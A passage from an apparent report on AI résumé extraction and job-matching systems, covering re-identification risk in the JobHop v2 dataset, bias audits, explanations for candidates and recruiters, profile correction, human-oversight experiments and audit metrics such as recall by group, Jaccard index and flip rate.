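| Dates given as | Possible pairs (*n*) | People with a unique pair |
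|---|---|---|
| Months | 14,400 | 94% |
| Quarters | 1,600 | 57% |
| Years | 100 | about 0.01% |

Recording job dates by quarter helps, but more than half of these people would still be unique. Recording only the year would hide almost everyone, though it would also make short jobs and gaps between jobs hard to study.

Real start dates tend to cluster, which makes people harder to tell apart. But careers in JobHop v2 average 5.6 jobs, and each extra job makes it less likely that two people share the same history. A rare combination of occupations may identify someone even without dates, for example if only one person in the dataset has been both a commercial diver and a court interpreter.

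A former colleague, or anyone who reads the diver's online profile, could then find the diver's entry and learn about their other jobs, education and periods without recorded work. The match wouldn't be certain, because the dataset doesn't include everyone in Flanders and might be missing another diver who became an interpreter, but it could still be convincing enough to cause harm.

Removing the rarest careers would protect these people, but it would also remove the examples a job recommender could use to learn unusual moves, such as those between male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

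### When checking for bias requires sensitive data

To check whether its software rejects disabled applicants more often than others, an employer has to know which applicants are disabled. Privacy rules restrict this kind of information, and many applicants would hesitate to give it to a company that is deciding whether to hire them.

The JobHop v2 paper calls for rigorous fairness checks across demographic groups before anyone uses a model trained on the data, but its extraction format has no field for sex, age or ethnicity. A developer would need to get that information elsewhere to run the checks.

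Some companies try to avoid the problem by guessing people's characteristics from their names. The UK Information Commissioner's Office objected to this practice in its 2024 findings and said the estimates are not accurate enough for monitoring bias. Such guesses failed badly in Keita and colleagues' experiment.

Wrong guesses tend to hide discrimination. Suppose an employer selects 50% of applicants from one group and 35% from another group of the same size. The impact ratio is 35/50, or 0.70, which is below the US warning level of 0.8. Now suppose that the auditor guesses each person's group correctly 80% of the time, whether or not the employer selected them:

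- Apparent rate for the first group: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 35% = 47%
- Apparent rate for the second group: 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 50% = 38%

The apparent ratio is 38/47, or 0.81, so the software seems to pass.

Asking applicants directly is more accurate, if enough of them answer. The employer can keep the answers apart from the applications, so that neither the recruiter nor the ranking model has access to them. An auditor would link the two sets of data, calculate the selection rates and then delete the link. This reduces the risk of misuse, but someone still has to hold the sensitive answers for a while, and people who decline to answer may differ from those who agree.

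Publishing audit results can also expose people. If an audit reports that the software rejected both applicants who use wheelchairs, colleagues may know who they are. Withholding figures for small groups avoids this, but leaves those groups without evidence of how the software treats them.

Counterfactual tests on invented résumés need no sensitive data from real applicants. They can show whether a model's output changes when a résumé has a different name or mentions a disability, but not how many real disabled applicants the software rejects.

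## Explanations: what candidates, recruiters and auditors can see

An unsuccessful job applicant may want to know whether the employer used software, what it recorded about them, why it scored them as it did, and what would have changed the result. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, Erin Kistler, who is suing Eightfold, could see the company's name in the web address but not her score.

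Recruiters and auditors have versions of the same questions:

| Question | Candidate | Recruiter | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did software play a part? | A notice before applying | Labels on everything the software produced | The version used at each stage |
| What did it record? | The whole profile, to look for errors | Which skills are stated and which inferred | Many profiles, with their source passages |
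| Why this score? | The main reasons, in plain words | Reasons to check against the résumé | The calculation, or a way to rerun it |
| What would have changed it? | Changes the person could make | Whether the person narrowly missed the cut-off | Scores for altered copies of applications |

Many candidates can't tell whether an employer has automated decisions about them. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment*, a 2025 study for the UK Information Commissioner's Office, used online focus groups with 33 people who had recently applied for jobs. Most believed that employers commonly automate decisions, but none could recall seeing any information about it while applying. They guessed whether decisions were automated from clues such as very fast rejections and identical emails.

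Participants wanted to be told, before or at the start of an application, that software was involved, what it measured and how much a human would oversee it. Most accepted software that checks basic requirements, but all disliked the idea of fully automated decisions. Many admitted they probably wouldn't look for the details, so a short notice on the application form may reach more people than a privacy policy. The sample leaned towards poorer and marginalised groups, and many participants had just had a run of rejections, so other applicants may be less critical.

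### One rejection, explained five ways

Suppose the shop worker applies for a supervisor's job, and the software awards points for five skills and passes anyone with at least 60.

| Skill | Points available | What the software found | Points awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train employees | 30 | Nothing (it missed "trained new staff") | 0 |
| Manage stock | 25 | "Ran the stockroom" | 25 |
| Plan staff rotas | 20 | Nothing (the worker has never done this) | 0 |
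| Handle complaints | 15 | "Dealt with complaints" | 15 |
| Use stock-control software | 10 | Nothing, but it inferred the skill from the job title | 10 |

The total is 50, so the worker fails. A correct profile would have scored 70.

An explanation of this result can omit factors that influenced it or cite factors that did not. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls the first fault incompleteness and the second unsoundness.

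The most basic explanation links each skill to its source passage. The worker would see that "manage stock" came from "ran the stockroom", that the stock-control skill has no source passage, and that no skill came from "trained new staff". The links don't show how much each skill counted. An auditor can test a link by deleting the passage and running the extraction again. If the skill remains, it has another source.

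A list of matched and missing skills is quicker to read. Here it would show three matches, with "train employees" and "plan staff rotas" missing. But "missing" can mean that the worker lacks the skill or that the software overlooked it. The list may also have little to do with the ranking. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) describes a commercial dashboard whose top candidate had an A grade despite a much lower skill match than the candidates below. Adding a missing skill or removing a matched one, then recalculating the score, shows whether the listed skills affect it.

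Feature weights show how much each skill contributed. In the example they are the points, but in more complex models a skill's effect can depend on the rest of the profile. Tools such as LIME and SHAP therefore estimate each feature's contribution to a single prediction. An outsider can also estimate weights by varying parts of a profile and recording the scores. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) applies this approach to a language model, using a method that economists developed to study human recruiters. Weights don't show the cut-off, so the worker wouldn't learn that they were ten points short. If the weights are right, removing a heavily weighted skill should lower the score more than removing a lightly weighted one.

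A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, such as "If your profile had included 'train employees', you would have passed." This is true, since the score would have been 80, but it is bad advice because the worker already trains employees and might take a course to learn how. Candidates therefore need to check their profile before acting on a counterfactual.

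*Unveiling the Potential of Counterfactuals Explanations in Employability* (Mazzine Barbosa de Oliveira, Goethals and colleagues, 2023) compared counterfactuals with feature weights on data from VDAB. The model predicted whether a set of skills would suit an unusually large number of jobs. For 1,000 CVs, a search program looked for a small set of changes that would turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one. It needed 3.3 changes on average and never more than five. Changing the five features that SHAP ranked highest reversed the prediction in only 27.2% of cases, and changing LIME's top five did so in 6.7%.

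The comparison favours the search program because, unlike LIME and SHAP, it looks for changes that reverse the prediction. Still, someone who treats a list of weights as career advice could learn five skills without changing the prediction.

Counterfactuals usually assume that everything else stays the same, but a person's place in a ranking also depends on the other applicants. *Explaining Expert Search and Team Formation Systems with ExES* (2024) searches for added skills that would move a person up a ranking, but some of its suggestions add the skills to the person's collaborators, which is not much use to a jobseeker. There may also be a second reason for the rejection. If the employer filters out anyone without a driving licence, adding "train employees" raises the worker's score to 80, but the worker is still rejected. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) makes the general point that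 an explanation can accurately reflect the rules and still give the person no way to change the outcome. Making the suggested change and rerunning the whole process, including the filters, shows whether the advice would work.

### Reasons written by a language model

The fifth kind of explanation is a written rationale, such as "strong stock experience, but no evidence of developing others". Although this kind is the easiest to read, it is also the least trustworthy, because a language model can write a plausible reason that did not affect the score.

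One test detects influences that the rationale leaves out. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) made pairs of job applications that differed in one respect and asked seven models whether to interview the applicant. They counted an influence as hidden if it had a statistically significant effect on the decisions but the models' reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

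All seven models had at least one hidden preference for women or for Black candidates, with effects of 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. One model, QwQ-32B, also had an acceptance rate 4.0 points higher for applicants whose résumés showed Spanish ability, mostly without citing it. The estimates are imprecise. About a third of the effects across the study's hiring, loan and university admission tasks had a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

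Another way to test an explanation is to add whatever information it lists as missing and run the model again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with quiz questions, where the "candidates" were mostly films and people with short profiles. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the fact listed as missing was already in the profile. In hiring, this would be like telling the shop worker that their résumé doesn't mention training staff when it does.

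In one of three sets of tests, adding the named fact changed the model's choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The other two showed no reliable difference. Irrelevant sentences sometimes changed the choice too, so an auditor who adds "train employees" to a résumé should also test a version with something unrelated added.

Asking a language model what would have changed its own decision is unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on tasks such as predicting from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The models then revised those details to try to reverse their own predictions. On the income task, 97% of the revisions worked, but they usually changed far more than necessary. When the models were asked for the smallest possible change, only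 36% worked. The models date from 2025 or earlier and none of the tasks involved hiring, but any employer could run the same check by feeding the suggested change back into the system.

### What each group prefers

In *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023) interviewed two candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives in the Netherlands to help design explanations for job recommendations. Each person saw a short text written by ChatGPT, a bar chart of feature weights, and a graph of the connections between a candidate and a vacancy. The researchers asked them to interpret each one and say what they would change.

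- **Candidates** preferred short, simple texts with the salary, travel distance and minimum requirements at the top. They found the full graph overwhelming.
- **Recruiters** also preferred text, but disagreed about its length. A longer text gave them more arguments for persuading a candidate or a company. They still wanted to check the CV and vacancy themselves.
- **Company representatives** preferred a simplified graph, which let them follow the main connections at a glance. One said they would simply trust a model that performed well if the graph looked reasonable.

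Nobody found the bar chart helpful as an explanation, partly because it gave weights to unfamiliar vacancies and other candidates. The candidates suggested showing the importance of their own skills instead.

The study had only two people in each group, so it can suggest designs but can't establish what candidates or recruiters generally want. The researchers also chose examples that looked sensible, so the interviews didn't show whether people would notice a bad explanation.

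### Do explanations improve decisions?

*Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (Schellingerhout, 2024) reports a follow-up study that tested this with 30 people. Participants chose the best match from a list twice, once with real explanations and once with random ones. Their ratings of trust, usefulness and transparency barely differed, and they chose correctly less often with the real explanations. Which choice counts as correct is debatable, since such answers often come from recruiters' own judgements. Still, people who rate random explanations about as highly as real ones are unlikely to notice a faulty one.

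Kalff and Simbeck found a similar gap between liking an explanation and understanding it. They showed 410 HR managers in Germany a recruitment dashboard, first without explanations and then with one of three kinds. All three raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard. The average number of correct answers to five factual questions often fell:

| Explanation added | Low AI literacy | Medium AI literacy | High AI literacy |
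|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| General ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

\* Statistically significant change.

The one clear improvement came from a group that started with an unusually low score, so part of it may be chance. The managers also rated their own AI literacy. Everyone saw the plain dashboard first, so tiredness could account for some of the declines.

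The format of a counterfactual may matter. In an experiment outside hiring, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested feature weights, single-value counterfactuals and counterfactuals with a range of values. Only the counterfactuals with ranges significantly improved both understanding and trust compared with no explanation. For the shop worker, one might be "any score from 60 to 100 would have passed".

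Explanations can also make people ignore what they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) studied 752 people who acted as hiring managers.

Participants first judged each candidate alone, then saw an AI recommendation and made a final decision. In the second half, they also had a rating of each candidate's personality fit, which they knew the AI did not have.

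That extra information raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when the AI's reasoning was hidden, but by 15.0 points when participants saw its full reasoning. Agreement with the AI in this half was 77.3% without the reasoning and 81.7% with it. The participants were online volunteers and the right answers came from a formula, so experienced recruiters might behave differently.

Other studies support this. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued explanations, but the explanations didn't significantly change how often they accepted a recommendation or how confident they felt. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people often spent very little time on explanations, especially when they already agreed with the AI. In the more positive *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), jobseekers trusted AI feedback with explanations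 more than their past experiences of hiring. But many of them had probably received no feedback in the past, so this doesn't show that the explanations were accurate or useful.

Participants in Schellingerhout's experiment asked for a clear link between each explanation and the CV or vacancy. Explanations with such links are also the easiest to check. None of these experiments measured whether the links help recruiters catch extraction errors. Measuring that would be more useful than another survey of trust.

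### The case for disclosing less

Vendors can argue that their scoring formula is a trade secret that competitors could copy, and this concern is realistic. If the software in the shop worker's case showed exact scores, a competitor could work out all the points by submitting six invented applications, one with all five skills and five that each leave out a different skill.

This is a reason to protect the formula, but not to hide a person's own profile, which reveals little about how the software weighs each skill. Mazzine Barbosa de Oliveira and colleagues argue that counterfactuals, if handled correctly, can explain a decision without exposing the model's inner workings. Someone who collected enough of them could still learn a lot about the model, so a vendor might limit how many each applicant can request. Auditors need more access, but they can test the system under a confidentiality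 agreement. Legal rights to an explanation may limit what a vendor can withhold.

The other argument against openness is that applicants will tailor their résumés to the score. A minority of Revealing Reality's participants, often those less confident with technology, feared that openness would reward people who are good at manipulating the system. Some entry-level applicants thought it would instead give everyone a more equal chance. But secrecy doesn't prevent tailoring. One participant in the graduate group described fitting as many keywords as possible into a CV and cover letter.

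Some tailoring makes the profile more accurate. If the shop worker changes "trained new staff" to "train employees", the software finds a skill they really have. But if they add "plan staff rotas" without having done it, the software credits them with a skill they lack. An employer can discourage false claims by asking about the decisive skills at interview. It could also publish the skills it looks for before people apply and show each applicant their own profile, while keeping the exact points and cut-off private.

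## Control: correcting a skill profile and overriding a recommendation

Candidates, recruiters and operators can change different parts of a matching system. Where the software allows it, candidates can limit the sources it uses, set preferences such as working hours, and confirm, delete or add skills. Recruiters can override a ranking, for example by interviewing someone below the cut-off. The operator, meaning the employer or supplier that runs the software, can change thresholds, freeze a version or switch the system off.

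Correcting a profile and overriding a recommendation can't replace each other. If a recruiter overrides the shop worker's rejection, the faulty profile remains and may cause the next one. Correcting the profile may make no difference if the cut-off is too strict.

### Correcting a profile

The shop worker's application for the supervisor's job scored 50 against a pass mark of 60, with "train employees" (30 points) missing and "use stock-control software" (10 points) invented. A full correction would take four steps:

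1. The worker opens the profile, checks each skill's provenance and sees that the software only inferred the stock-control skill from the job title.
2. The worker rejects the stock-control skill and adds "train employees", pointing to "trained new staff" as evidence.
3. The system changes the record. It stores the rejection as well as removing the skill, so that later updates can take it into account.
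4. The system recalculates every match score that used the old profile. The worker loses 10 points, gains 30 and passes with 70.

A worker who added the missing skill but kept the invented one would score 80. Candidates therefore have a strong reason to report missing skills but little reason to report errors in their favour, so employers can't rely on them to remove invented skills.

Deleting a skill from the visible list may not change the candidate's score if the ranking model reads the original résumé or a stored embedding of it. Errors can also remain in copies and other documents. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals, one of whom put AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager. Correcting the profile would not correct a summary like that, or a shortlist that someone had already downloaded. The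 system would need to record where it had sent each profile and send the correction there too.

An inferred skill can reappear in a profile after someone rejects it. At the next update, the software will infer the stock-control skill from the same job title again unless it first checks the stored rejection. That check can fail if the taxonomy's publisher has since renamed the skill's entry or merged it with another.

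Finally, a new score of 70 doesn't help the candidate if the employer has already hired someone else, which may be the case. Showing candidates their profiles before any scoring would avoid this problem, but it would slow down hiring and favour people who can respond quickly. Some designs also block a faulty profile before matching.

Candidates can try to fix the problem themselves by rewriting their résumés in the employer's words, but some of the recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed treated résumés that matched a job advertisement very closely as a sign of AI use. Correcting the profile while keeping the original wording attached would probably look less suspicious.

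There is little evidence on how well corrections work in practice. Forster and colleagues recommend testing whether a system accepts corrections, but their framework is a proposal and has no test results.

### Steering job suggestions

People don't always want to use the skills they have. Suppose the shop worker has hurt their back and no longer wants stockroom work. If the only option is to delete "manage stock", the warehouse suggestions may stop, but the worker also loses 25 points in the application for the supervisor's job. A separate setting, such as "don't suggest jobs based on this skill", would avoid that loss.

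Jobseekers may also want to choose how different the suggested jobs are from their current work. Johary and colleagues measured the distance between a person's last occupation and the suggested ones on a scale that reaches 4 for a completely different occupational group. In the JobHop v2 data, the jobs people took next averaged 2.95. Suggestions from the researchers' own system averaged 1.66, and those from a plain embedding search averaged 0.26, so the search mostly suggested the job people already had.

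Real moves include some that people made reluctantly, so 2.95 isn't necessarily the right target. A control that ranges from "similar work" to "something new" would let jobseekers decide. The more distant suggestions would probably include more jobs they couldn't get.

Candidates may also want to exclude a source, such as an old online profile or their clicks on a jobs website. To exclude it fully, the system must remove any skills that came only from that source, which it can't do without a record of where each skill came from.

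### Typing, uploading or talking

The way people supply their skills affects both their control and the work involved:

| Method | Control | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Typing skills into a form | The person chooses every entry. | High: they have to remember their skills and find the right categories. |
| Uploading a résumé | The person controls the document, but not what the software extracts from it. | Low at first, but checking the result takes time. |
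| Talking to a chatbot | The person can explain things in their own words, but the chatbot chooses the questions and summarises the answers. | Moderate to high: they have to answer the questions and then check the summary. |

Forster and colleagues note that manual entry gives the most direct control but still needs checking, because people can enter inconsistent information. For chatbots, they suggest testing whether people with comparable profiles get comparable follow-up questions. They did not measure how long any method takes.

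Uploading a résumé and then editing the resulting skill profile may be a good compromise, but it can still be a lot of work. In an earlier experiment, a language model listed an average of 50 skills per résumé. At ten seconds per skill, checking a profile that long would take more than eight minutes. Someone who applied to 40 employers with separate systems would need about five and a half hours, which few people are likely to spend. In the focus groups run by Revealing Reality, some jobseekers described applying as a numbers game and used quick-apply buttons to reach as many employers as possible.

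The system could instead ask only about skills it inferred and required skills it didn't find. In the shop worker's case, it would ask three questions, about stock-control software, training staff and planning rotas. This would take much less time, though it would show applicants which skills to claim.

### Constraining the extractor

Developers can prevent some errors by limiting what the software may extract. Johary and colleagues published an example of such limits in the prompt they used to turn Flemish résumés into the JobHop v2 dataset.

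The prompt includes the instruction "extract only what is explicitly present". The model must copy job titles exactly, put a dash where information is missing, and not invent a month when the résumé gives only a year. The main exception is a standardised job title, which the model has to infer. For the shop worker, the rule should exclude the stock-control skill. It would also exclude skills that most readers would assume, such as driving a bus when the résumé gives only the job title "bus driver".

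A stricter rule covers skills: "Extract ONLY technical skills/tools. Ignore soft skills." Under this rule, the shop worker would probably lose "trained new staff" and "dealt with complaints", and might also lose "ran the stockroom" because it doesn't name a tool. The worker would then score between 0 and 25 for the supervisor's job, compared with 70 for a correct profile. The rule may suit a dataset about careers but would be a poor choice for selecting supervisors or care workers.

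The prompt also restricts some answers to fixed options, such as "internship" or "freelance" for the type of contract, but it lets the model list skills as free text. Limiting skills to a taxonomy would prevent nonsense entries such as "nexus", but it would lose any real skill that the taxonomy lacks. If the software always had to pick an entry, it might also replace such a skill with a similar but wrong one.

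For occupations, Johary and colleagues used confidence thresholds. A classifier predicts an ESCO occupation from the job title and description, and the system accepts the top prediction if its confidence is above 0.45. Otherwise, the system runs the classifier again on the standardised title and requires a confidence above 0.85. The second threshold is higher because the fallback is meant to be cautious. If both attempts fail, the system records the occupation as "unknown".

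The same approach could work for skills, but it would probably do the most harm to people who describe their skills in unusual words. For example, "helped the new people settle in" might match "train employees" with a confidence of only 0.4 and be dropped. Abstaining is less harmful if the system then prompts the person to confirm or reject the skill, and if the matching software doesn't treat an unknown skill as a missing one.

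It is unclear how many skills the extraction misses because of these limits. In a test on 200 résumés, it scored 83.9% against human labels, but this figure covers all the extracted information, with no separate result for skills. The model may also fail to follow its prompt. For about 12.6% of the résumés, the model's first output was incorrectly formatted, although a retry fixed all of them. Correctly formatted output can still contain errors, as Zhao and Wei point out in discussing a benchmark of résumés in several languages and layouts.

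Zhao and Wei also describe the opposite approach, in which a language model fills in sparse résumés. This may recover real skills, but it can also record a plausible but false guess as evidence about the person. A safer version would present the additions as questions until the person confirms them.

### What operators can change

Operators can limit the effect of extraction errors by adjusting the cut-off score. Lowering it from 60 to 50 would let the shop worker through despite the faulty profile, along with others whose low scores were correct. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models that screen résumés, recommends calibrating the models for each job, possibly with a small pilot study. One reason is that a model can change a résumé's score without changing its recommendation to shortlist or reject, so selecting by score can produce a different shortlist from selecting by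 recommendation.

The audit also found that all four models tested chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When the stronger one came first, two of the models chose the weaker résumé more than half the time. An operator could run each comparison in both orders and send the pair to a recruiter if the results differ.

Freezing the software version prevents the supplier from changing it during a hiring round, so people who apply on Friday get the same treatment as people who applied on Monday. It also keeps any known errors in place until the round ends. An employer that uses another company's model can freeze it only for as long as that company keeps the version available.

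Switching the system off requires enough staff to read the applications. Switching it off doesn't remove scores that recruiters have already seen, so the operator may need to withdraw those scores and repeat the decisions they affected.

### Do reviewers catch biased advice?

Employers often rely on human review as the main safeguard, and some laws require human oversight. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well human review works in an experiment with 528 people recruited online. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, depending on the version of the experiment. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers excluded scenarios in which participants chose that person, so every remaining choice favoured either the White or the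 non-White candidates by two to one.

Participants first chose without AI, then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real language models. The results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, were:

| AI advice | Advice that favoured White candidates | Chance that participants favoured White candidates |
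|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% | 75% |
| Severely pro-White | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately pro-non-White | 26% | 25% |
| Severely pro-non-White | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias in the advice almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Even those who rated the advice as poor sometimes followed it. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make choices about 13 percentage points less stereotypical, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

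The study's design made it easy to use the AI's advice as a tiebreaker, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good and participants had to favour one group. A reviewer who sees only one shortlist also can't easily tell bias from chance. Real recruiters might behave differently because they have more experience and more at stake.

An experiment with professionals had only partly more encouraging results. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with one of two AI systems. The "generic" AI used sex and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" AI used neither. The researchers told participants with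 an AI which one they had.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic system from discriminating. Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the advice 55% of the time. Choosing at random between two applicants would match the advice about half the time, so they were far from obedient. But overriding the AI didn't always make decisions fairer. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because the professionals sometimes overrode it to suit their own preferences.

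Payment may have encouraged some of this, since participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

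The best evidence for human review comes from recruiters doing their normal work. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 candidate searches at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters saw a list of AI recommendations, which they could examine or skip before searching the CV database themselves. The database hid candidates' names, photos and sex.

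Recruiters working alone produced more gender-balanced results than the AI alone, after taking qualifications into account. Those who examined the AI's list and then searched for more candidates produced the most balanced results. However, recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so differences between jobs could explain some of the effect.

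Reviewers at Jobindex had more opportunity to correct the AI than those in the Wilson experiment, because they opened an average of 24 CVs per job and could add people the AI had missed. People can also rely less on AI recommendations once they notice that these are biased, as in an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach that Wilson and colleagues cite. But just telling people about the bias didn't have this effect in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues.

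Reviewers seem more likely to follow the AI when candidates are closely matched, time is short or the advice fits their own preferences. High-quality AI can also make people less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both used such AI.

The recruiters interviewed by Surati and colleagues generally felt in control, but many rarely checked the AI's output. One said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of candidates that an AI agent had approved. Even a recruiter who reviews that 15% carefully can't reverse the AI's decisions about the other 85% without looking at them too. Some recruiters also used AI to write the job requirements, interview questions and scoring guides, so it had influenced their decisions before they saw any candidates. These were volunteers describing their own habits, and other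 recruiters may check more.

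## Auditing: tests and calculations for an extraction and matching system

An audit can reveal patterns that are not visible in a single shortlist, because the auditor examines many profiles together or gives the system test cases with known correct answers.

Most published bias tests start late in the process, with clean text. Gerszberg and colleagues, for example, converted PDF résumés to text, repaired the formatting errors by hand and kept, for each job category, the five résumés that had changed least. This suited a study of how language models judge applicants, but it removed the errors that an extraction audit is meant to find. A full audit tests the stages in the order the data passes through them, because an early error affects every later stage.

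### Checking extracted skills by group

The auditor first draws a random sample of résumés from each group and asks trained people to list the skills in each one. They shouldn't see the software's output, which could influence them. At least two people should check each résumé, because even experts often disagree about which skills a text contains. The auditor then calculates recall and precision separately for each group. One average isn't enough. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, points out that errors in hiring data often differ in severity between protected groups. Forster and colleagues suggest comparing languages, communication styles and career paths as well.

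Résumés that the software can't read at all should stay in the sample with a recall of zero, because dropping them would hide the worst errors.

Fifty résumés per group, with 20 skills each, give the auditor 1,000 skills to check in each group. If the software finds 80% of them and its errors are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. But the software can miss a dozen skills at once when a page is garbled. If errors on the same résumé have a correlation of 0.2, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 2.2, to 5.4 points. An auditor who ignores this clustering is more likely to mistake noise for a difference between groups.

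Hand-checking shows which skills in the résumé the software missed, but not which skills the person forgot to write down.

### Counting who gets which skills

The next test needs no hand-checking. For each skill, the auditor calculates each group's share of the people credited with it, and flags the skill if that share differs greatly from the group's share of all profiles. Because ESCO lists so many skills, Forster and colleagues suggest using its hierarchy to group them, then looking more closely at clusters whose skills differ widely from one another. In their hypothetical example, 87% of the profiles with "cleaning" are female-coded and 91% of those with "electrical engineering" are male-coded. They also suggest linking each cluster to salaries and vacancies to show whether the software is steering a group towards worse-paid work.

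A skewed distribution doesn't prove an error, since more women than men may really have done cleaning work, and a balanced one doesn't prove accuracy. If 60 women and 40 men in a sample can train employees and the software credits 36 of each, the counts are equal, but recall is 60% for the women and 90% for the men. The counts are therefore most useful for choosing which skills to check by hand.

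### Changing the cues and comparing the skills

Counterfactual tests show whether the extractor responds to cues about a person's group. Forster and colleagues propose two for interview transcripts but report no results from either.

In the first test, the auditor replaces gendered expressions, such as pronouns and stereotyped job titles, with their counterparts and runs the extraction again. In the second, the auditor adds a phrase stereotypical of a group to a neutral transcript and checks whether the extracted skills shift towards those that past data associate with that group. The phrase must not be evidence of any skill. "I have three children" would work, but "I like everything spotless" is some evidence of cleaning experience, so a change in the profile might be reasonable.

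The Jaccard index measures how similar the two resulting skill sets, *A* and *B*, are:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The Jaccard index of two sets of skills is the number of skills in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Suppose an interviewer's notes call a shop worker "she", and the software extracts "train employees", "manage stock", "handle complaints" and "clean store". If the notes say "he" instead, it extracts the first three and "supervise staff". The sets share three of the five skills extracted in total, so the index is 3/5, or 0.6.

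The auditor should also run the unchanged notes twice. If the index averages 0.85 between two identical runs and 0.80 between the original and swapped versions, most of the variation is unrelated to gender. Near-duplicate skills should count as one, or harmless switches between them will lower the index.

The index doesn't show who benefits, so the auditor also needs to identify and count the skills that appear only in the male or only in the female versions. The index also treats all skills as equally important, although some affect a match score much more than others. Recalculating the score shows whether a change in the profile matters for a particular job.

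Recent datasets show how carefully an auditor has to control the text. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) pairs freelancers' profiles that differ only in gendered words, including grammatical endings. It acknowledges that the pairs don't cover names, career gaps or identities beyond the two grammatical genders. *Beyond the Name* uses cues of three strengths for each of five ethnic groups, with two independently written passages for each combination of group and strength. If only one of the two passages lowers a score, the cause is more likely its wording than the ethnicity it signals.

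*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) works on a larger scale, with 100 profiles for each of 177 occupations and eight versions of each profile. It puts demographic information in a standard block near the top of the résumé, which makes the versions easy to compare. Few real résumés contain such a block, so the results may not apply to résumés with subtler cues.

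For a chatbot, the auditor also has to run whole simulated conversations with matched answers to test whether it would ask a woman different questions, because editing a finished transcript can't show this.

### Testing stability

A profile shouldn't depend on how the applicant saved the file. To test this, the auditor submits the same résumé as a PDF, a Word document and plain text, in one column and in two, and runs each version more than once. Columns matter because software that reads straight across the page can mix unrelated lines. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (2025) describes a system at Alibaba that reconstructs the reading order first. The Jaccard index works for the skill lists here too, while a flip rate suits decisions:

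flip rate = comparisons whose outcome changes / all comparisons

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, used this measure on 102 synthetic candidates for 17 occupations. They wrote each résumé in five forms: the original bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and text with errors typical of file conversion. An automatic check removed versions that had lost a required fact or gained a skill. Language models then scored every résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of candidates for the same job.

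The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78.1% of the pairs where one candidate was stronger, but 29.6% of its comparisons changed when the presentation changed. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 64.4% and 41.4%. The only breakdown by type of change is for Qwen2.5 7B, where conversion errors changed the most comparisons (47.2%) and extra words the fewest (25.2%).

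Some of these flips are minor. About a fifth of the comparisons were between equally qualified candidates, and a tie that becomes a narrow lead counts as a flip. The models were also small, and larger ones may be more stable. But a stable system can still be inaccurate. A keyword search changed its result in only 4.0% of comparisons but picked the stronger candidate 48.8% of the time, which is no better than chance.

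### The 2022 audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

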